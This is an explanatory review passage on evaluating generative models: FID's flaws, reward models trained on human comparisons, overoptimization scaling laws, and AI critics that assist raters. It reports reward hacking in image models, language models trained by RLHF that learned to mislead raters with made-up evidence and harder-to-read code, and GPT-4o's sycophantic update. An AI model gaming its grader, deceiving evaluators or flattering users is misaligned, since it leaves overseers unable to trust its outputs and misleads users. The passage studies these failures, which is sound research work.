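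FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ ),

where Tr adds up the numbers on the table's diagonal. Lower is better. With a single feature this becomes (difference of means)² + (difference of standard deviations)².

Suppose the feature has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in real images. One generator's images are all a little off, with a mean of 6.5 and the right standard deviation, so its distance is (6.5 − 5)² = 2.25. Another generator gets the mean right, but its images are too similar, with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its distance is also (0.5 − 2)² = 2.25. As *CADMA* (2026) points out, a single number cannot show whether a model is better because its images are more realistic or because they are more varied.

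A third generator produces only images with a feature value of exactly 3 or 7, in equal numbers. Its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2, so its distance is zero, even though most real images have values it never produces. The formula uses only means and spreads, which completely describe values that follow a bell curve but may not completely describe others.

### Realistic images with poor scores

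Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, compared FID with human judgment. They generated images with 41 models and asked more than 1,000 people whether individual images were real or generated. A higher error rate means more realistic images, and 50% would mean people were guessing. These are the results for pictures of bedrooms, in order of FID. The last column shows the distance calculated with the same formula using features from DINOv2, a newer network trained on a large collection of images without category labels.

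| Model | Type | FID | Human error rate | Distance with DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 15% | 548 |
| ADM with dropout | Diffusion | 2.20 | 39% | 60 |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14% | 636 |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 22% | 240 |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 3.58 | 21% | 440 |
| iDDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 30% | 166 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 27% | 230 |
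| Consistency | Consistency model | 8.27 | 16% | 429 |

The three diffusion models fooled people most often, but two of them ranked sixth and seventh out of eight on FID. Projected GAN fooled people least often but ranked third on FID. Diffusion models also had a clear lead in fooling people on two of the other three image sets, and on faces they fooled people about as often as GANs did.

Inception's features caused most of the problem. The network learned to name objects, so its features for a bedroom mostly reflect one object in the room. Using DINOv2's features instead gives almost the same ranking as human judgments. Stein and colleagues recommended DINOv2 after comparing nine networks partly on these judgments, so some of the agreement may come from choosing a network that matched them well.

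Their human test measures only realism, so a model that does well on it could still deserve a poor FID if its pictures lack variety. One version of the diffusion model DiT used a setting that made its pictures more typical of their category. People found them more realistic than the standard version's, but FID worsened from 2.80 to 17.24, partly because the pictures were less varied. Stein and colleagues found that a lack of variety did not explain their results in general. GigaGAN, for example, was less varied than most of the diffusion models but had a better FID than several of them.

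Diffusion models learn by prediction, much as Meena did. A program adds a known amount of random noise to a real picture, and the network learns to predict the noise. After training, it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until a picture appears. Every training step has a right answer, so training never requires judging a finished picture. A GAN gets all its guidance from a grader. Diffusion produced the most realistic images without one, though differences in size and design also matter. FID, the standard metric, often ranked those images behind the ones from GANs, so a field that chose its methods by FID alone might have given up on diffusion.

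Later metrics fixed some of these faults. In 2024 Jayasumana and colleagues proposed CMMD, which, as *TRIG* (2026) explains, replaces both parts of FID. Its features come from CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. It uses the maximum mean discrepancy in place of means and spreads, comparing how similar images are within each set with how similar they are across the two sets. This measure would detect the generator that produces only 3s and 7s. But researchers have been slow to switch, and *Tortoise and Hare Guidance* (2025) still describes FID as ubiquitous.

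FID does not measure whether a picture matches a request, which became a further problem when users began to describe the picture they wanted in words. Researchers often added CLIPScore, which uses CLIP to measure how well a picture fits its caption. In tests reported in *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), two models got higher CLIPScores than real photographs with their own captions, though people thought the photographs fitted best. Combining the metrics helped little. *Evaluating Text-to-Image and Text-to-Video Synthesis with a Conditional Fréchet Distance* (2025) reports that a weighted mix of FID and CLIPScore ranked images with 60% accuracy on the dataset used to choose the weights, but only 30% on another dataset, worse than either metric alone.

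### Graders trained on people's choices

In 2023 several groups began to train graders directly on human choices between pictures. For *ImageReward* (2023), annotators rated images on how well they matched the prompt, how realistic they were and whether they were harmless, then ranked them, which produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 prompts. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) describes a cheaper approach, a web app where people typed their own prompts and picked the better of two images. It collected over 500,000 choices from people who knew what they had wanted because they had written the prompts. Their preferences differed, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same data to fit separate preferences for the 631 most active users.

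Developers could also train image models to score well with these graders, and at first this worked. *An Evaluation Framework for Product Images Background Inpainting based on Human Feedback* (2024) reports that ImageReward's developers used it to tune a diffusion model, and that another group used a similar grader to significantly improve Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator.

*Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that with more training, scores kept rising while the pictures got worse. This happened both with graders of general appeal and with graders of how well a picture fits its prompt. Training commonly produced pictures full of visual artifacts that still scored highly. Combining several graders reduced the problem only partly, presumably because they failed to penalize some of the same flaws. Adding a small grader, trained on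 a curated set of examples to penalize artifacts, made the images noticeably more realistic. Developers can also stop training before the decline begins, but *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) argues that this leaves the cause in place.

One cause is the step in reinforcement learning that subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the spread. If four pictures score 0.80, 0.80, 0.80 and 0.81, the last gets a weight of +1.7 and the others −0.6, the same as if the scores had been 0, 0, 0 and 1. A difference that may be noise therefore affects training as much as a large one. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) replaces the scores with win rates. A model compares every pair of pictures in the group, and each picture's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. This makes training less sensitive to small errors in the scores, but it would not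 correct a consistent bias. If the grader always favoured glossy pictures, they would still beat the others.

By 2026 developers were combining these remedies. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a grader trained on about five million pairs of votes on pictures from more than 100 models. Its developers removed careless voters and randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the training pictures so that the grader would depend less on them. They then added separate rewards for including what the prompt specified and leaving out what it did not, plus a penalty for the kinds of reward hacking that people had already noticed.

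### Comparing image models by vote

Those votes came from an arena, a website where users see two pictures from unnamed models and choose the better one. Software turns the votes into a rating for each model. The survey *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) calls arena rankings the de facto gold standard for overall comparisons, and the largest arena has collected millions of votes on more than 50 models. Teams still use automatic graders for everyday development because they may want to compare dozens of versions in a week, and arena rankings are too slow for that.

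Arena votes provide some of the best evidence that training against learned graders can work. *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) compares an image model before and after reinforcement learning. The model's overall score from an automatic judge, trained on the labels of 80 professional artists, rose from 55.23 to 57.84, and its arena rating for image editing rose from 1256 to 1349. On the usual rating scale, a 93-point lead means winning about 63% of direct comparisons, which is a clear but moderate improvement.

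An arena is a less independent check when developers train on its votes. If its users like saturated colours, a grader trained on their votes will favour them too, and a model trained with that grader will then do well in the same arena. Testing with different people, or with experts who have time to look closely, would show how much of the gain extends beyond that arena.

### Going beyond the examples

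Training models to predict their data improved both fields a lot without a reliable grader, but the most it can achieve is a match to that data. A perfect version of Meena would write replies just like those in its data, including the same share of vague ones. A perfect diffusion model of bedrooms would make pictures that people couldn't tell from photographs. That is enough if the goal is realism, but the training objective doesn't reward a picture better than any in the data, because it would count as a prediction error. FID has a similar limit, because an improvement worsens the score if it moves the averages or spreads of the features away from those of the real images.

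Developers can still get results that are better than the average training example. They can remove bad examples, as Meena's developers did with messages that were repeated more than 100 times or copied largely from the message before. They can also favour typical outputs, which made the DiT pictures more realistic but less varied. Prediction can also cancel out individual mistakes. If 70% of writers give the right date for a battle and the rest give many different wrong ones, the most probable answer is right more often than the average writer. And a model can combine a style from one picture with a subject from another, so its best outputs may be unlike anything in the data.

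These methods can probably take a model past most of the people whose work it learned from, and give it a wider range than any one of them. They help less with surpassing the best of those people, because mistakes cancel out only where most people are right, and an exceptional picture is not typical. A model may occasionally produce one by combining what it has learned, but a person or a grader has to recognize it before training can make such pictures more common. Graders trained on people's choices could in principle do this, but it is hard to tell from the arena ratings whether they have, because the ratings compare models with each other and not with the best illustrators and photographers.

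## Graders learned from human comparisons, from 2017

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind made it practical to train graders on human comparisons, working with simulated robots and video games. They asked people which of two outputs was better, trained a model to predict the answers, and used that model, called a reward model, as the grader. The image graders of 2023 used the same method.

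### A backflip from 900 comparisons

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. It is hard to write a formula for a good backflip, or to demonstrate one for a robot whose body is unlike a human's, but people can tell which of two attempts looks better. The researchers watched pairs of clips, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. After 900 choices, which took less than an hour, the robot could do one backflip after another and land upright.

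While the robot practised and learned to get higher scores from the reward model, software showed a person pairs of clips from this practice, and the reward model learned to predict the person's choices as they accumulated. The researchers asked for comparisons because people found it much easier to be consistent when comparing clips than when scoring them.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on tasks that already had a scoring formula, which they hid from the AI. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons worked nearly as well as the formula. Results on seven Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, compared with $25 for computing. Human feedback was therefore already affordable for tasks that people could judge in a few seconds.

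The comparisons had to continue throughout training. In one test with simulated feedback, all the comparisons came from the start of training, and the program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. Its reward model had learned only part of the goal, and there were no new comparisons that could have corrected it.

### Turning choices into scores

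A reward model gives each output a number, r. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952, turns two of these numbers into the probability that a person will prefer output A to output B:

P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Chess ratings work similarly, and a lead of 1 here corresponds to about 174 points on the usual chess scale.

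Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss, which for each pair is −log P(the person's choice). If the model gives one version of the sisters' story a score of 1.5 and another 0.5, it predicts a 73% probability that a reader will prefer the first. The loss is 0.31 if the reader does and 1.31 if the reader prefers the second, in which case the correction to the gap between the scores is almost three times as large. Over thousands of pairs, the scores settle at the values that best predict people's choices.

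People also misclick and lose concentration. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers were random, which caps the predicted probability of any answer at 95% and stops a single mistake from causing a huge correction to the grader.

Because the formula gives each output only one score, it can't represent differences in taste among readers. If half of readers prefer an ornate story and half prefer a plain one, the two stories get equal scores, just as they would if nobody could tell them apart in quality.

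### From Reddit summaries to InstructGPT

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts. They started with a language model trained to imitate summaries that people had written of their own posts. Labelers compared pairs of summaries of the same post, and the reward model learned from about 65,000 of these comparisons. Finally, the researchers used reinforcement learning to train the summarizer to score well with the reward model, using a million summaries that the summarizer wrote during training.

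The reward in this last step included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[ π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ].

Here x is the post, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training writes that summary, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting model. β sets the strength of the penalty and was 0.05 in the main experiments. If training has made a summary 100 times more probable, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or about 0.23. Averaged over the summaries the model writes, the log term is the KL divergence from the starting model. The penalty keeps the model from writing only one kind of summary and keeps its summaries similar to those the reward model has learned to judge.

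Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had learned only by imitation, the rate was 43%. For a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback, it was about 65%, even after correcting for the model's longer summaries.

The new grader also remained useful for longer than ROUGE. When labelers chose between summaries from the imitation models, ROUGE agreed with them about 57% of the time. For summaries from the human-feedback model, ROUGE did no better than chance, while the reward models still agreed with the labelers 62% of the time.

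Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, extended the method to nearly any written request and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers and ranked the model's outputs, four to nine at a time, so each prompt produced 6 to 36 comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when trained on them as separate examples. Ouyang and colleagues solved this by averaging the loss over all comparisons from a prompt and making one update.

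Labelers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. At equal size, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. These models are now obsolete, but one comparison is still relevant to what training on easily graded tasks can achieve. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two large public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. This improved GPT-3, but labelers still preferred InstructGPT 78% of the time over the FLAN model and 79% over the T0 model. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that such collections lack variety and favour tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of customers' requests.

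Training on human preferences also made the model worse at some standard language tests. Mixing in next-word prediction on general text reversed much of this decline without making labelers like the answers less.

### What labeler agreement means

A reward model can only be as consistent as the choices it learns from. The table shows how often two judges preferred the same output. Judges choosing at random would agree 50% of the time.

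| Task | Judges | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | Two labelers | 72% |
| Reddit summaries | Two researchers | 73% |
| Reddit summaries | A labeler and a researcher | 77% |
| News summaries | Two labelers | 66.9% |
| News summaries | The reward model and a labeler | 66.5% |
| InstructGPT | Two labelers | 72.6% |
| InstructGPT | The reward model and a labeler it learned from | 72.4% |
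| InstructGPT | The reward model and a labeler it did not learn from | 69.6% |

The reward models predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler's choice did. How much room this left for improvement depends on why the labelers disagreed. Labelers would agree 73% of the time if every pair had a better answer and each labeler independently picked it 84% of the time, since 0.84² + 0.16² ≈ 0.73. They would also agree about 73% of the time if 45% of pairs were obvious and the rest were toss-ups. A perfect predictor of the majority's choice would match a single labeler 84% of the time in the first case but only 73% in the second. A reward model that matched a labeler 72% of the time could therefore improve a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

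The summarization data point towards the first case. When Stiennon and colleagues took the majority choice of three labelers, agreement with the researchers rose from 72% to 77%. The first case predicts a rise to about 78%, whereas more votes would not help with pure toss-ups. Researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed. So a majority view usually existed, although this doesn't prove that the minority was wrong.

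Stiennon and colleagues still collected only one choice for most pairs, to cover as many pairs as possible. Each doubling of the data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points. If that rate continued, another ten points would take more than 500 times as many comparisons. Doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 points and required no extra comparisons.

A reward model can agree with people on most comparisons and still make systematic errors. Labelers edited some summaries to improve them, and the larger reward model preferred the improved version 82.8% of the time, almost as often as other people did (84.1%). But when the edit made the summary shorter, the reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. It had learned to favour longer summaries, which a model in training can easily produce. Labelers can also share a bias,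 such as choosing answers that only look correct, and the reward model will then learn it.

### Overoptimization

Stiennon and colleagues also tested what happens when a model optimizes too hard for its reward model. They trained summarizers with penalties of different strengths and asked labelers to judge the results. Light optimization produced better summaries. With more optimization, the summaries got worse even though the reward model predicted further improvement, and eventually the reward model's scores correlated negatively with labelers' preferences.

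Measuring this curve precisely would have taken a huge number of human judgments. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead simulated the human judge with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in 100,000 pairs, and used these labels to train and test proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

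They measured optimization by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The gain in gold score followed one formula for best-of-n selection and another for reinforcement learning:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b log d).

In both formulas, a describes the initial benefit and b how quickly the proxy becomes misleading. Their values depend on the proxy and the method. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

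The invented values a = 1 and b = 0.2 illustrate the first formula. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n determines d.

| Answers drawn (n) | KL divergence | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,400 | 6.24 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0 |

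The gain peaks at d = a/(2b) = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 answers, and falls to zero at d = 5. In this example, drawing 100 answers would give a developer 94% of the greatest possible gain, and drawing enough to lose it all would be impractical. The number of answers in best-of-n therefore doesn't have to be chosen very precisely, because d grows so slowly with n.

Reinforcement learning can move much further from the starting model because each update builds on the last. With the invented values a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gain in the second formula peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5 and falls to zero at d = 12.2. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed a larger KL divergence than best-of-n to get the same improvement, so the two methods can't be compared by d alone. Reinforcement learning also reached a higher peak gold score.

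In reinforcement learning, the gain peaked later and higher with larger proxies, because b fell smoothly as proxy size increased while a stayed the same. In the example, lowering b from 0.4 to 0.35 moves the peak from d = 4.5 to d = 6.4 and raises the gain there from 1.8 to 2.2.

More comparisons also raised the gold score and reduced overoptimization, though the pattern was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped a lot, but training on the same ones four times didn't. The threshold of 2,000 was about the same for large and small proxies, but some of OpenAI's other results contradicted that finding, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere.

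The penalty for drifting from the starting model had much the same effect as stopping training early. It made training settle at a shorter distance from the starting model but did not improve the gold score at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Collecting fresh comparisons should help more, for the same reason as in Pong. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each one. If a and b stay the same and the distances add up, the formula gives an extra gain of b × d × log k. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 4.5 from 1.8 to 4.3. This estimate is probably optimistic because the assumptions can't hold for very many short rounds. Each round also needs new human judgments.

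### Why the gold score falls

Random errors alone would not usually produce this decline. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same spread, true quality rises on average by half of any increase in the proxy score.

Systematic errors are a more likely cause. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on ordinary answers, where the longer ones are better. The model learns to always score longer answers higher. Optimization then produces answers far longer than any in the training data, and the extra length no longer improves them. The researchers think this kind of failure, on outputs unlike the training data, caused most of the decline.

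Extreme random errors are another possible cause. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that the result depends on how quickly large errors become rare. Errors have a heavy tail if large ones become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. Formally, an error X has a heavy tail if e^(tx) × P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. Errors on a bell curve become rare much faster, so they have a light tail.

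With heavy-tailed errors, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score without writing better answers, despite the penalty for drifting. Suppose a grader wrongly gives a score of at least 100 to one answer in a million. If the model produces such answers 1% of the time, its average score rises by at least 1, with a KL divergence of only 0.08. Now suppose one answer in a billion wrongly gets at least 1,000. Producing those answers 0.1% of the time also raises the average by at least 1, but with a KL divergence of only 0.013, so exploiting more extreme errors takes less drift. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, scoring 100 on 1% of answers would require a KL divergence of about 50.

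If a grader's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, a weaker penalty leads to better answers, without limit if quality has no limit. Developers can avoid heavy tails by restricting the range of scores, since a grader that gives marks out of ten can't be wrong by 1,000 points.

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that their scores looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. If a model used the highest-scoring string 1% of the time, its average score would rise by only 0.026, at a KL divergence of 13. A stronger search might find worse errors.

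If reward models generally have light-tailed errors, heavy tails don't explain the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. Kwa and colleagues think the errors in that experiment probably depended on the quality of the answers. One of their examples shows that such errors can cause a decline even when they are light-tailed and average out to zero. In the example, quality follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exactly right about very good and very bad answers, but its scores for middling ones, within one standard deviation of the average, have random errors with a standard deviation of 2. More than 99% of the answers that score above 4 are middling ones with large positive errors, because excellent answers are much rarer than large errors. Raising the cutoff for choosing answers from 2 to 4 therefore lowers their average quality from about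 0.6 to about 0.3, whereas with a perfect grader it would rise. A grader for short stories could easily have this problem if it were most erratic on competent, unremarkable work.

### Later tests of the curve

Other experiments support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact formulas. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for newer methods that train a language model directly on human comparisons, without a separate reward model. GPT-4's choices stood in for gold judgments. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, but a quadratic in d, like the one for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The 2026 image generators whose pictures got worse as their scores rose also fit the general pattern. These results don't establish that the same formulas apply to the rubrics that developers later used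 as rewards.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the simulated experiment with newer models and focused on the amount of data. Their gold judge had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score each reached with best-of-n, for n up to 8,192.

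This peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M), plus a constant, where M is the number of comparisons. Their theory explains why growth should be this slow. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of m answers beats the average by about √(2 log m) standard deviations. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so even perfect use of the data can't produce a gain that grows faster than √(log M).

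On this curve, a second improvement as large as the one from raising M from 600 to 300,000 would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on log M fitted almost as well, and on that curve the same improvement would take 150 million comparisons. Human labelers could not supply close to either number.

These results extend the 2022 findings but do not fully confirm them. The fits describe how high the gold score peaks, but not how fast it falls afterwards. With best-of-n, that fall might be hard to see anyway. In the worked example, drawing 8,192 answers reaches only d = 2.8, where the gain has fallen from 1.25 to 1.23. Aouad and colleagues used no human labels, and they simulated an idealized form of reinforcement learning rather than training a language model against their proxies.

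They also drew all the answers they compared from the starting model. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons during training, as Christiano and colleagues did, gets labels for the new kinds of answers the model has learned to write. The √(log M) limit assumes that nobody chooses pairs this way, so it may be too pessimistic for developers who can keep asking people.

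## Misled human raters and AI help for them, 2018 to 2026

Collecting more comparisons helps only if people mostly choose the better answer. If they favour answers that only look correct, training on their choices may produce a model whose answers are harder for them to judge.

### Raters misled by training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They used two tasks with known answers so they could tell real improvement from apparent improvement. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Raters had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, the model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run it on their own tests. The reading task had 35 raters, mostly teachers,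 writers, editors and students, and the programming task had ten engineering and computer science students.

The researchers then compared each model before and after reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried one reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, the chatbot equivalent of the image arenas. There were too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so the researchers imitated their raters, who typically wrote two or three simple tests per program. The researchers rewarded a program if it passed the two simplest tests for its problem, out of an average of 34.

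| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' error rate, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters accepted | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' true accuracy barely changed. With the task-specific reward, raters ended up doing worse than if they had tossed a coin.

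The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, the reading model sometimes switched from arguing for one answer to arguing for the other. Afterwards its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The programs became harder to read, so raters relied more on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed. One such program passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full set.

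The raters tried at least as hard after the model was trained as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled raters far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem.

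The models were small, with about 7 billion parameters, and raters with much more time would surely have caught more mistakes. But much of the feedback that companies collect comes from people who spend about a minute on each answer. Wen and colleagues expect the same problem in more open-ended tasks, though they did not test any. It would be harder to detect there because those tasks lack the answer key that the researchers needed to find their raters' mistakes.

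### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a related problem with its chatbot ChatGPT, which hundreds of millions of people used. On 24 April 2025 it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the chatbot's models, and four days later it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

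The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

In OpenAI's tests before release, the update generally scored well on standard sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of these tests specifically measured flattery. After talking with the model, some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released the update because users liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

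So a few experienced testers noticed something that didn't show up in a far larger number of user ratings. It's hard to know how much to conclude from this, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had similar doubts about models that turned out fine. It has still committed to blocking releases based on such judgments, even when the user data look good.

OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blames too much focus on short-term feedback and adds that no single default personality can suit 500 million weekly users. These problems need different solutions. Some users may approve of a flattering reply and later regret following its advice, and asking them again after a month would give a better grade. Others may enjoy a lot of encouragement. They haven't made a mistake, so OpenAI's plan to let users choose among several personalities would suit them better than a more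 accurate grader.

### Choosing models by public vote

Companies also use people's votes to choose which version of a model to release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by such votes, let some companies test several unreleased versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in 2025.

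This is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and some of the winner's advantage is luck. Singh and colleagues measured this by submitting two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, each with a margin of error of about 21 points, and four other models ranked between them. If that is a 95% margin and the errors are independent, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 21 points too high on average.

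Real versions also differ, which gives a company more to select from. Two versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect the real preferences of the Arena's voters, which the company's own customers may not share. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%. Its win rate on a test made from Arena prompts rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the benefits on other tasks were limited.

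Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that Cohere's model appeared in fewer comparisons than its rivals. Their main recommendation is to publish every score, including those of private versions. This would reveal when a version was selected for a lucky score, but it would not make voters more careful.

### Mistakes and differences of taste

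One proposed remedy for unreliable raters is to have AI help them judge. Like using a larger panel of raters, this can correct mistakes but not resolve differences of taste.

Suppose readers compare an ornate version of the sisters' story with a plain one, and half prefer each style. In the plain version, an aunt who dies in the first scene answers the telephone in the last, and every reader who notices this mistake prefers the ornate version. If 20% of readers notice, the ornate version gets 60% of the votes. An AI critic that points out the mistake might make these readers better judges by raising the share who notice to 90%, and the ornate version would then get 95%. Once the writer fixes the mistake, the vote is split evenly, and pointing out further facts about the stories may not change it.

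A critic might still change the vote by arguing eloquently that ornate prose is old-fashioned. Readers would then agree with one another more often, making their choices easier for a reward model to predict, but this would only show that the critic was persuasive. To test whether help makes judges more accurate, researchers need an independent way to establish the right answer, so most experiments use questions with known answers or deliberately planted faults.

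### Model-written critiques

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained a model to point out faults in short summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Labelers then listed all the faults they could find in a summary, sometimes with help from eight of the model's critiques. Some summaries were deliberately misleading, and their writers had recorded the fault they planted.

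Labelers found the planted fault 45% of the time with the critiques and 27% without them. They didn't seem to accept every suggestion uncritically, because the writers judged about the same share of the labelers' criticisms to be valid with help (71%) as without it (73%). The critiques also made labelers stricter, lowering their average rating of the model's own summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

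The benefit was less clear for comparisons, which reward models usually learn from. Saunders and colleagues tested whether critiques brought one person's choices closer to the combined judgment of five people working without help. Human-written critiques did, but the improvement from model-written critiques was small enough to be due to chance.

Two other results raise doubts about using critiques for subjective tasks. The method assumes that a criticism is easier to judge than the work itself, but labelers agreed on which of two critiques was more helpful only about 75% of the time, no more often than they agreed on which of two summaries was better. The models also seemed to detect poor summaries without being able to explain what was wrong with them. They chose the better of two summaries more often when they scored the summaries directly than when the choice depended on the faults they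 could describe, and this gap did not shrink in larger models.

Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that critiques may not work as a training signal where labelers' preferences differ, since somebody could object to any output. They suggest that a critic could instead list many possible objections and let each person pick the ones that matter to them, which would make it easier to adapt a model to individual tastes.

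*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI later applied the method to computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and wrote down what they had done. They then rated critiques of the altered code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4. For bugs that ChatGPT had made itself, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time. The human critics typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each critique.

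CriticGPT also reported more imaginary bugs than people did. Contractors who edited its critiques caught about as many real bugs as CriticGPT alone but reported fewer imaginary ones.

This success depended on the planted bugs, since critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect this is because raters agree less about a critique when they have no known bug to check it against. Writing has some equivalents of a planted bug, such as the dead aunt. An editor could also make a good paragraph duller on purpose, but this would be a reliable test only if readers agreed that the new version was worse.

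McAleese and colleagues also tried CriticGPT on more general requests. They gave it answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated flawless, most of which did not involve code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer with its critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewers found a problem that substantially lowered their rating. When a second contractor rated answers that had been rated flawless, without a critique, the rating was similarly poor only 6% of the time.

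This is promising, but the comparison favours the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A persuasive but wrong complaint could also lower a rating, and these answers had no planted faults to check the complaints against. The researchers did not train a new model on the assisted ratings to see if it improved, because that would have been too expensive. They warn that critics could introduce consistent biases of their own.

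### Splitting a task into parts

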